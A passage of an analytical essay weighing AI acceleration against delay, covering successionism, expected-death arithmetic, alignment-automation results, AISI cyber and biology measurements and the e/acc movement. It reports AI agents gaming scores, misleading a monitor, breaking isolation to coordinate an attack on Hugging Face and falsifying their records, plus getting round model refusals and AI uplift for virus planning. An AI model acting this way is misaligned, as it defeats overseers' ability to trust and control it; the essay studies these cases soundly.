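Other supporters have high standards for a successor. The market researcher Dan Faggella organised a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave for saying so in what was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Still, anyone who thinks only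 some AIs would be worthy has a reason to oppose a race in which the first AI to arrive takes over.

People who resist replacement by AI are often accused of speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of it in 2015. The accusation has some force against someone who would prefer any human future, however miserable, to any AI future, but none against someone who objects to killing eight billion people, because that objection doesn't require ranking species.

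A bolder answer, quoted in the discussion of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, is that people have the right to defend themselves and their descendants even if somebody proves that another kind of being would be "more optimal". A commenter objected that AI company founders could claim the same right to ignore arguments and protect their businesses. But the cases differ, because people don't endanger the founders' lives by defending their own.

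*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that AI risk is painful to think about, and that an ideology presenting humanity's replacement by AI as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may well explain some of the ideology's appeal, but a comforting belief can still be true, so Sutton's reasons need an answer whatever his motives are.

### Whether a delay can have lasting effects

Barnett doubts that anyone can know whether delay would improve the far future. Even with plenty of data, experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so he thinks a claim about effects over billions of years isn't credible.

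Charlie Guthmann answered that some long-term questions are easier to answer than others. Someone living five million years ago could not have predicted much about human history, but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees. Extinction is an especially easy case because it is permanent. It is much harder to know whether the survivors of the AI transition would have a long and good future.

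Barnett's better objection is that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone it. Suppose a delay cuts the risk of a takeover from 20 to 15 per cent. If people who avoid the takeover then face a 1 per cent risk each year of losing control in some other way, they keep control for another 100 years on average. The delay then gains an average of only five years of human control. If the yearly risk later falls to one in a million, the same delay gains 50,000 years.

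Denkenberger thinks humanity will probably, but not certainly, lose control eventually. Even a 1 per cent chance of reaching the safer world would make the delay worth about 500 years of human control on average. For someone who counts future lives equally, a small chance of a lasting effect is enough to justify the delay, though Barnett is right that an effect on the far future isn't guaranteed.

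A delay could also have a lasting effect if AI takes over anyway. People could use the extra time to give it better values, and Ord notes that an early improvement could last for millions of years if those values become fixed. To dismiss this, Barnett would have to show that AI civilisations end up with much the same values wherever they start. Richardson thinks the opposite is more likely, because artificial minds could vary so much.

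Barnett also says he can't find a historical case where extra caution before a momentous change was clearly right, and asks whether Britain should have industrialised more slowly. Perhaps it shouldn't have, but Parliament could still protect workers by passing factory laws decades after the first mills opened, whereas no one could correct a mistake with AI if it had killed everyone.

The benefits of AI are hard to predict too. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggested that the faster the world changes, the shorter the period anyone can forecast. If economic growth became ten times as fast, a forecast that now works for a few decades might work for only a few years. Barnett expects AI to transform medicine and the economy, so if Grilo is right, Barnett should be less confident about how many lives it would save in its first decade.

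### Counting the deaths from delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If only deaths matter, and AI would have prevented all 62 million yearly deaths, removing one point of risk justifies a delay of up to about 1.3 years.

Barnett would accept one year for ten points and refuse ten years for one, which fits this calculation.

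| Delay | Reduction in extinction risk | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 percentage points | 62 million | 800 million |
| 10 years | 1 percentage point | 620 million | 80 million |

However, he puts the deaths from a ten-year delay at "nearly a billion", well above the 620 million expected at the current death rate. At a billion deaths a decade, one percentage point of risk would be worth only about ten months of delay, instead of almost 16. Bostrom's basic 2026 model overstates early deaths by even more, since it assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, or about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting.

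AI would not prevent every death, either. Guthmann noted that many people smoke and drink heavily even though they know they shouldn't. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 2.6 years. If it would prevent fewer than about 13 per cent, even the ten-year delay that Barnett rejects would save more lives than it lost.

Guthmann's point about slow drug approval supports delay less than it seems to. If approval takes seven years, an AI that arrives a year late still produces its cures a year late. The loss is smaller only if something other than AI determines when the cures arrive, such as a shortage of laboratories that would exist whether or not AI was delayed.

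How long the people saved would live also matters. If AI medicine gave everyone ten extra years, a year's delay would deprive 62 million people of 620 million years of life. In an extinction, each person would lose those ten years as well as the 40 they already expect. One percentage point of extinction risk would then mean an expected loss of 4 billion years of life, equivalent to about 6.5 years of delay. If the medicine let people live for many centuries, the equivalent delay would return to about 1.3 years.

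Some people would also treat the two kinds of death differently, because a developer who launches a dangerous AI kills people, whereas a regulator who delays AI fails to save them. Accelerationists reply that a government that forbids AI research is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. This comparison has the same weakness as Bostrom's surgery analogy, because an operation endangers only the patient.

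A person can disagree with Barnett about the ten-year delay without counting 10^23 future people. If the next seven generations count as much as the people alive now, and each has eight billion members, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 640 million expected lives. That is slightly more than the 620 million deaths during the delay. Someone who cares about their descendants for a couple of centuries could therefore accept the delay in exchange for that reduction, whatever they think about settling the galaxy.

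The choice of moral standard matters most when the risk is very small. Grilo guesses that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million, which amounts to 800 expected deaths. That many people die every seven minutes, so if only present lives count, removing the whole risk would justify a delay of no more than seven minutes. Under the cosmic estimate that each year of delay loses one ten-billionth of the future's value, it would justify a delay of 1,000 years.

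## Evidence on how easy the safer path is

An extinction risk of one in ten million justifies almost no delay in developing AI, but a very high risk justifies a long delay if the extra time makes AI safer. Nobody can measure this risk directly, because human extinction has never happened. But in 2025 and 2026 researchers measured how easily developers can remove dangerous behaviour from AI systems, and how fast AI is making it easier to attack computers and work with biological viruses.

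### Repairing faults that tests can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's AI Claude Opus 4.8 do the work of alignment researchers. It tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models that anyone can download. The behaviours included deception, power seeking, agreeing with a user's mistakes (sycophancy) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

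For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and receive a score. It could also read what the other copies had tried. The rules forbade it to train on the test questions or copy good behaviour from a more capable AI.

The score came from three to five published tests for each fault. On each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had closed:

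share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one test. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third scores 40 per cent, compared with 57 per cent under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

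Claude reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the best method also improved on the original model in a test Claude had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Petri, an auditing program that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations, found less of it in almost every case.

This work was cheap, at about $4 an hour for each copy of Claude. Five copies working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea at $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with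 20 per cent for the human researchers.

The comparison is unfair to the humans, who could not test and revise their ideas. Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points too high. The unseen tests are a good check on this kind of inflation, so the evidence that Claude's methods work is stronger than the evidence that they are better than people's.

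A method can also reduce a fault without removing it. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, the runs using the whole system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap on sycophancy. That improvement would be welcome in a chatbot but not enough for a system that could do great damage by misbehaving once.

A second experiment is closer to the work supporters of a slowdown would want to use the time for. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 examples, whereas the published training of another model, Tülu 3, used roughly 300,000 comparisons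 between answers. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the result provides little evidence about faults that Petri doesn't test for.

AI may also help with less tidy problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. People will face that problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Still, Chen and colleagues warn that their own results may not extend to research where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

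They also expect alignment research to slow down as faults become harder to observe. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If one trial took three days instead of half an hour, 150 trials split among five machines would take 90 days. Researchers also can't design a trial for a fault they haven't thought of.

A monitoring program and a second review found cheating by Claude in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these 39 methods was among the successes that Chen and colleagues reported. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitor caught. The researchers also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

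### What 1,200 agents did together

Companies run agents by the thousand, so even a cheating rate of 2.4 per cent makes some cheating likely. If each agent in a group of 100 independently had a 2.4 per cent chance of cheating, there would be a 91 per cent chance that at least one did. The attack on Hugging Face in July, which alarmed Amodei, is an example of how much one agent can start.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

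OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. An agent stuck on one found a way to leave messages for others, and about 1,200 agents eventually took part. They divided up the work of finding a way to cheat, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

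One interpretation of this is fairly reassuring. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the trouble began with broken tasks and poor isolation, both of which engineers can fix. Barnett could call it the kind of early mistake an industry learns from. But OpenAI still had to pause in September after a model reached the internet, so two months of learning had not made its security reliable.

Other findings are harder to dismiss as engineering errors. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They also researched how to alter the records they expected the scorer to check. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, though all those they saw were minor. Chen and colleagues included this general kind of cheating among their ten faults, but they tested one model at a time, which would not show what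 hundreds of agents do once they can organise.

The investigation mainly covered one week, and its data missed a small part of the activity. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though the investigators say it held back nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. They chose this week because something had gone wrong in it, so they can't estimate from it how often large groups of agents behave this way.

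### How long defenders have

Even if developers can't prevent every attack, defenders may be able to prepare. The most capable models are usually closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer, who can watch for misuse and ban users. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have been less capable. Defenders with access to the best closed models can therefore look for weaknesses before everyone has an equally capable model without the same controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much time they might have.

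AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts this lead at 4 to 7 months. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would normally require more than ten years of experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

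Through most of 2025, the best closed models led the best open ones by 6 to 10 months. How much a month's lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can, and a lead of 6 to 10 months means tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long.

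Two closed models then beat the trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI reported these results in April, so with a lead of 4 to 7 months, the same abilities would have become available to everyone between August and November 2026.

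That may not have happened. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the latest jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. In that test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, so the lead may have grown again.

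Safety training in open-weight models gives defenders little extra time. Kimi K3 helped with attacks despite its safeguards, and AISI easily got round the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. People who download a model can often remove its tendency to refuse. Leaving offensive skills out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi 3.1, should be harder to undo.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt with a cheap model had a 2 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded.

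Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly people repair their software. Suppose a new closed model makes it possible to find a set of flaws, and owners fix 30 per cent of the remaining ones each month. If attackers get a similar model ten months later, about 3 per cent of the flaws remain. After seven months the figure is 8 per cent, and after four months it is 24 per cent. A small hospital that gets neither early access nor prompt repairs would be no better prepared after ten months than after four.

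AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run company. AISI also did not test how much the same models would help the people defending the network. It repeats official advice to use AI in defence, but that advice doesn't show how well AI defends. An estimate of the balance between attack and defence would need trials in which both sides had AI and the defenders had time to prepare.

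### Biology is harder to defend

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60 per cent. Answering questions differs greatly from laboratory work, so AISI also looked at practical tasks. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

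The danger depends on where the fivefold increase started. If the share of novices who could write the plan rose from 1 to 5 per cent, nearly all would still be unable to, but if it rose from 15 to 75 per cent, most could. Writing a plan is also only one step in producing a virus. People who need an AI to write it are probably worse than average at carrying it out, so the number who could produce a virus should rise by less than five times. But AISI also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help, so the practical steps are a weaker protection than they used to be.

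None of these measurements covers defence, which takes much longer. A company can install a software patch in a day, but fitting air filters in every public building could take years. AISI measured the lead of closed models only for cyber tasks and cautions against applying it to other abilities. If the lead in biology were similar, filters ordered when a dangerous closed model appeared might not be in place until years after a dangerous open model appeared.

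### Four ways to survive advanced AI

Good alignment and good defences are two of several things that might save humanity, and humanity may need only one of them to work. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper then describes four "survival stories" in which one of these steps fails, each with its own difficulties.

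| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical plateau** | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Progress has been fast, and AI may speed up AI research |
| **Cultural plateau** | People ban research that would make AI powerful enough | Every country has to agree, although each could gain by carrying on |
| **Alignment** | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | AI and people may compete for resources and control |
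| **Oversight** | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Small risks of failure add up over a long time |

They use "destruction" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. Vredenburgh, who wrote a reply, would add a future in which people survive but live very badly.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, because a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. Let T, C, A and O be the chances that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the supposition that those before it have failed. The probability of destruction is then

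(1 − T)(1 − C)(1 − A)(1 − O).

If each has an even chance, destruction has a probability of 6.25 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, the figure is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.01 per cent. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. (The preprint mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which are about 34 and 99.99 per cent.)

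The formula is useful because optimists who apply it have to say what they are relying on. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that one of the two plateaus will happen still has to be 75 per cent confident in alignment and oversight together to get the risk down to 5 per cent. AISI's doubling times give no sign that a technical plateau is near. A supporter of e/acc can't count on the cultural plateau either, because that plateau is the ban the movement opposes. If neither plateau has any chance of happening, getting the risk down to 5 per cent requires 95 per cent confidence in alignment and oversight together.

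Alignment and oversight may also fail together. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that abandoned their assigned tasks also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. If misaligned systems tend to do this, oversight is least reliable when alignment has failed. Cappelen and colleagues describe someone who puts T, C, A and O at 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent, which makes the probability of destruction 21.6 per cent. If failed alignment reduced the chance of successful oversight from 40 to 10 per cent, that probability would rise to 32.4 per cent.

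Their main objection to oversight is that small yearly risks add up. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent becomes a 63 per cent risk over 1,000 years. To keep the total below 5 per cent over that period, people would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in 20,000. A defender of oversight can answer that safety methods will improve. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds about 10 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to keep outpacing old safety methods for a while, which would push the yearly risk back up. The events of 2026 fit that expectation, but a few months can't show whether the pattern will last for centuries.

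### Can preventing accidents be a mistake?

Cappelen and colleagues think people are most likely to ban dangerous AI research after a serious accident. They imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is frightened enough to stop AI research, and in 2040 a more powerful system evades the device and destroys humanity. Without the device, the loss of the city might have led to a ban in time.

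Suppose the accident would have killed 100,000 people and raised the chance of a lasting ban by five percentage points. Suppose also that the ban would have cut the risk of extinction by ten points. Preventing the accident then saves 100,000 lives but adds half a point to the risk of extinction, or 40 million expected deaths. But developers also learn from preventing accidents. If what they learn lowers the later risk by more than half a point, prevention is better even by this calculation. This can't happen in the story of the city, where the 2030 device is assumed to be no help in 2040.

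Cappelen and colleagues suggest that more safety work should aim at "accident leveraging", which means making it more likely that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They also see some reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for the damage they cause over rules that require a licence in advance, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accident. They do not conclude, however, that people should let every accident happen.

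Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that doing so would lead to a ban, because companies could describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a misaligned AI might cause no small accidents before a large one.

Vredenburgh gives a different reason why a warning might never come. Some risks build up gradually as more institutions depend on AI and on one another. She compares this to the years before the financial crisis, when banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing failed visibly until the whole system was fragile. She proposes testing the system's resilience, as central banks now do with stress tests, instead of waiting for part of it to break.

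She is also pessimistic that careful reasoning by governments will lead to a ban. Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each new model adds 0.05 per cent. The regulator will approve every model, but after 100 of them the total risk is almost 5 per cent. Caution would require a ban if the regulator judged the whole series, but not if it judged each model separately, and the rule doesn't specify which to do.

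In her view, the moral problem creates a dilemma for supporters of accidents. A regulator who weakens safety rules in the hope of an accident uses the victims as a means to an end. One who weakens them only to encourage growth may escape that charge, but then it is a matter of luck whether an accident of the right size happens.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that some warnings can come without a disaster. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of its investigators called it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. The incident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace. Much of what people know about it comes from safety researchers who had access to the records, so investigations and tests such as AISI's can produce warnings as well as prevent accidents. But governments find a warning without victims easier to ignore, and both Washington and Beijing have so far rejected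 a slowdown.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, unions in many countries might demand a ban on more advanced systems. Gradual job losses would be less effective, because workers might blame themselves and governments could buy off those who were discontented. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, for now, support accelerationist policies and oppose measures that soften the effects of automation.

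This odd alliance with e/acc could go wrong in ways its proposers describe. Mass unemployment might increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities, or bring to power authoritarian governments that would not cooperate on a ban. Unions would have little reason to trust campaigners who had helped cause the job losses. Dangerous systems might also exist before companies had automated enough work to provoke a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors need to see profits before they will pay for more powerful models, so widespread automation should come first. That reply is weaker if investors will pay for many years because they expect profits later.

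### Putting the evidence into the model

The favourable results on alignment lower both r, the risk on the fast path, and s, the risk on the safer one. A repair that takes two days and costs about $1,000 doesn't need a slowdown, and a company in a hurry would probably make it anyway. In the earlier example, r is 20 per cent, s is 5 per cent and delay loses 2 per cent of the value. Suppose that faults of the kind Chen and colleagues repaired account for 6 of the 20 points, and that s already assumes such repairs. If developers on the fast path make them too, r falls to 14 per cent and s stays at 5. The uptake that the safer path needs then rises from about 11 to about 20 per cent, which to that extent strengthens the accelerationist case.

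The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, should raise estimates of r, though perhaps not by much. Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be 1 or 20 per cent, and that such an incident is twice as likely if it is 20, should raise their average estimate from 10.5 to about 13.7 per cent. The incident is harder to reconcile with an estimate near zero based on the belief that ordinary commercial development would keep AI under control. It can't show whether the risk of catastrophe is 5 or 50 per cent, because it was not a catastrophe and nobody knows how many incidents of this size to expect before one.

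Much less is known about s, because it depends on how much of the remaining danger a year or two of extra research would remove. Claude quickly reduced faults that tests can measure, but neither people nor AI can yet measure progress on faults that will appear only in more capable systems. The best delay in Bostrom's basic model depends on how fast research removes the risk of catastrophe, and the alignment results do not show that rate.

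The experiments also provide little evidence about c, the share of value lost to delay. They measured the money and hours needed for safety work, which are tiny for known faults. Most of c consists of the deaths and lost benefits while people wait, which depend on what advanced AI could do for medicine and how soon. AISI's estimate does suggest a limit on how much value a delay by the closed developers alone could lose. If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in other abilities, as they do in cyber tasks, and keep improving at the same rate, they would provide the postponed benefits about 4 to 7 months late, however long the closed developers waited. They would bring the postponed dangers at the same time, so the gain in safety would have the same limit unless the open developers slowed down too.

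## Internet manifestos and philosophical arguments compared

New evidence about AI can change someone's view of how fast to go only if they know what that view depends on. Some of the positions in this debate come from social media posts and open letters, and others from long papers with equations. A reader can ask the same four questions about each:

1. Has the author defined the main terms?
2. Has the author stated the premises?
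3. Has the author explained what would change the conclusion?
4. Has the author answered the strongest objection?

These four questions test whether other people can argue with a position, not whether it is true. An astrologer could define every term and still be wrong. The health warning "Smoking kills" is true even though it fails all four tests, and anyone who doubts it can look up research that passes them.

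The table uses the best-known texts for each position. For e/acc, these are the 2022 notes by Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, and for d/acc, Buterin's 2023 and 2025 essays. The popular case for a pause comes from the 2023 open letter and the later statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The last two rows cover Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and Barnett's EA Forum post, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*.

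| | Terms defined? | Premises stated? | What would change the conclusion? | Strongest objection answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e/acc** | No. "Utility" does much of the work and has no definition | Partly. The notes list claims about physics but skip the step to what people ought to do | No. The notes ask for "faith" in the process | No. They never discuss people who die without wanting a successor |
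| **d/acc** | Partly. The "d" has four meanings, though Buterin explains defence and admits borderline cases | Yes. He explains why defence needs deliberate help | Partly. He names the stronger measure he would turn to, but no threshold for it | Mostly. He came back to short timelines in 2025, but has no plan for knowledge too dangerous to spread |
| **Popular case for a pause** | Partly. GPT-4 is a clear reference point, but "more powerful" has no measure | Partly. The letter describes the danger but hardly explains why six months would help | Partly. The later statement sets conditions that nobody knows how to measure | Partly. The letter turns to governments if companies refuse, but does not explain how to bind rival states |
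| **Bostrom's paper** | Partly. The quantities are exact, but he leaves AGI and superintelligence undefined | Yes. He lists his assumptions | Yes. His tables show how the best delay changes with each assumption | Partly. He discusses failed pauses but leaves future generations for other work |
| **Barnett's post** | Partly. He never specifies how fast "accelerating" is | Yes. He thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it | Yes. He gives one delay he would accept and one he would refuse | Mostly. He takes on Bostrom's case for caution, though his replies are open to dispute |

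In a list of "counter-points" for their opponents, the e/acc notes call attachment to the human form "awfully anthropocentric" and compare it to the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. They also argue that if all our ancestor species had feared an evolutionary fork, humans would never have emerged. That may be so, but the fact that we gained from a past fork gives a species about to lose by one no reason to welcome it. The notes also warn against holding civilisation in "static equilibrium", which hardly anybody who wants slower AI has proposed.

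Bostrom's lack of definitions is a more surprising fault. He says his points don't depend on exactly where one draws the line between AGI and superintelligence, which is true of his simplest model, where people either launch or don't. But developers can't follow his advice to pause after reaching AGI unless they can tell when they have reached it.

Buterin acknowledges several of his essay's faults. He concedes that a critic could accuse him of "shoehorning" for describing tools that help people reach agreement as a kind of defence. After many pages on defensive technology, he admits he has not yet dealt with "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. His 2025 essay has a section on what he calls "the hard question" of short timelines. In the passage Bitcoinist quotes about a worldwide hardware pause, he doesn't specify what would convince him that liability rules were not enough.

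Barnett's post is the easiest to check against events, because he states what he relies on. He wrote in January 2026 that current models seemed ethical in the vast majority of conversations, and that he saw no evidence that this was an act. The attack on Hugging Face six months later matters to his case but doesn't refute it, because most conversations with AI still go well. Bad news about AI would hardly affect his other premise. He prefers a "presumption of liberty" to a presumption of caution, because a society can usually enforce caution only by coercing people.

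The choice of texts is a little unfair to both sides. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares would do better on the second question than an open letter. A supporter of e/acc could object that the founders never meant their notes as a treatise, though they haven't published a fuller account.

### One label, incompatible beliefs

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, asked in June 2026 what was going on with e/acc. She had been discussing which accelerationists a planned documentary should interview. An earlier film, *The AI Doc*, had given Jezos perhaps more screen time than any other optimist, and she wondered whether he represented anyone else's views.

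She thought e/acc seemed to involve two incompatible beliefs at different times. One is that AI will be incredibly powerful and ought to replace us because it is better than us. The other is that AI will be ordinary, or will arrive slowly, and is therefore safe enough to speed up a bit. She had also noticed that optimists tend to argue for things most AI safety researchers already accept, such as that AI could cure diseases and that technology has generally been good, which can't explain why the two sides disagree. The three or so e/accs she had spoken to each had their own highly unorthodox views.

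Grace suspected that the movement barely exists. In her view, it survives because it annoys its opponents, journalists need someone to represent the other side, and some people enjoy playing the villain. She thought the real opposition might be someone at an AI company who has heard a little about the risk but never got around to thinking about it. She asked readers to correct her, and many tried.

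One reader asked for an example of anyone in e/acc claiming that AI would be slow and therefore safe, a fair request because her post doesn't name anybody. Others thought she was looking for accelerationists in the wrong place. They said that people who consider a catastrophe very unlikely have an obvious reason to want AI soon, but mostly get on with their work instead of writing about it on forums. Another reader divided the movement into three camps: followers of Nick Land, people who fear that AI will be held back as nuclear power was and exaggerate for effect, and people who see AI regulation as a grab for power over open-source developers or China.

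In the most interesting reconstruction, many accelerationists worry less about rogue AI than about their political opponents capturing the industry and using AI to stay in power. They would accept double the risk of rogue AI to halve the risk of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad and at most one can happen, this exchange is worthwhile only when the risk of rogue AI is less than half the risk of tyranny. For example, if the risk of rogue AI is 1 per cent and the risk of tyranny is 20 per cent, the exchange lowers the total risk from 21 to 12 per cent. If the risks are 15 and 20 per cent, it raises the total from 35 to 40 per cent.

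That is a real argument with a clear condition, but it is unclear how many people in e/acc hold it. One participant warned the others against inventing a serious opponent who mostly doesn't exist. That warning is useful for describing the movement, but the argument can help someone judge how fast AI should advance, regardless of who thought of it.

### Whether incoherence counts against the policy

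Another reader suggested that e/acc is best understood as part of an alliance whose members want the same policy for different reasons, so it doesn't matter much whether those reasons are consistent.

An alliance like this can be right about the policy even though at most one group within it is right about the reason. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is an ordinary technology and a 10 per cent chance that it will be a worthy successor to humanity. If either would be enough to justify speed, the chance that speed is justified is at least 40 per cent, because the two beliefs can't both be true and their probabilities therefore add.

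The groups agree on less than their shared slogan suggests. Someone who thinks AI is ordinary should be content with ordinary safety law, and should change their mind if AI turns out to be extraordinary. Someone who hopes AI will replace humans might not count the loss of human control as a failure. They also differ on the conditional view, that speed is right only if the dangers are easy to avoid. Those who think AI is ordinary can accept this view and believe the dangers are easy to avoid, while those who hope for replacement may not think avoiding them is necessary.

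People who want to slow AI down have the same difficulty. Grace pointed out that AI safety includes people who think AI should stop and people who think Anthropic should take over the world as fast as possible. A participant from a rural American state said that neighbours who protest against data centres talk about farmland, water and electricity prices, and never mention an AI apocalypse. Their reasons don't make limits on data centres a bad idea, but if a company offered to pay for the electricity and build on waste ground, these neighbours might stop protesting, and people who want to slow AI down would lose them as allies.

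### What a label does besides argue

People can join a movement without agreeing on an argument because the label is useful in other ways. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* is by a writer who looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He associates the movement with subjects he used to discuss on the mailing list of the extropians, an earlier group of technology enthusiasts. He also likes its radically libertarian slant, though he says he is more moderate in practice. He seems to be choosing a group to belong to at least as much as endorsing a conclusion.

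People can be drawn to a label before they know what it means. When Jezos invited Twitter to join e/acc in May 2022, several users replied by asking what it was. The New Atlantis also quotes the political scientist Samo Burja, who lamented that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword". The investor Joe Lonsdale later promoted e/acc on his podcast as a "cultural counterforce" to people who distrust technology and an antidote to gloomy science fiction. He also called it a cohesive framework, but much of what he admired was its mood.

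Buterin recruits more openly, telling accelerationists near the end of his 2023 essay that d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc, and effective altruists that it is a re-branding of one of their own ideas. He makes similar appeals to libertarians, public health advocates and several other groups. He thinks the AI safety movement has little to offer developers because its main message to them is "you should just stop". He finds e/acc's message to them, "you're already a hero just the way you are", understandably appealing. He intends d/acc to give developers something to build.

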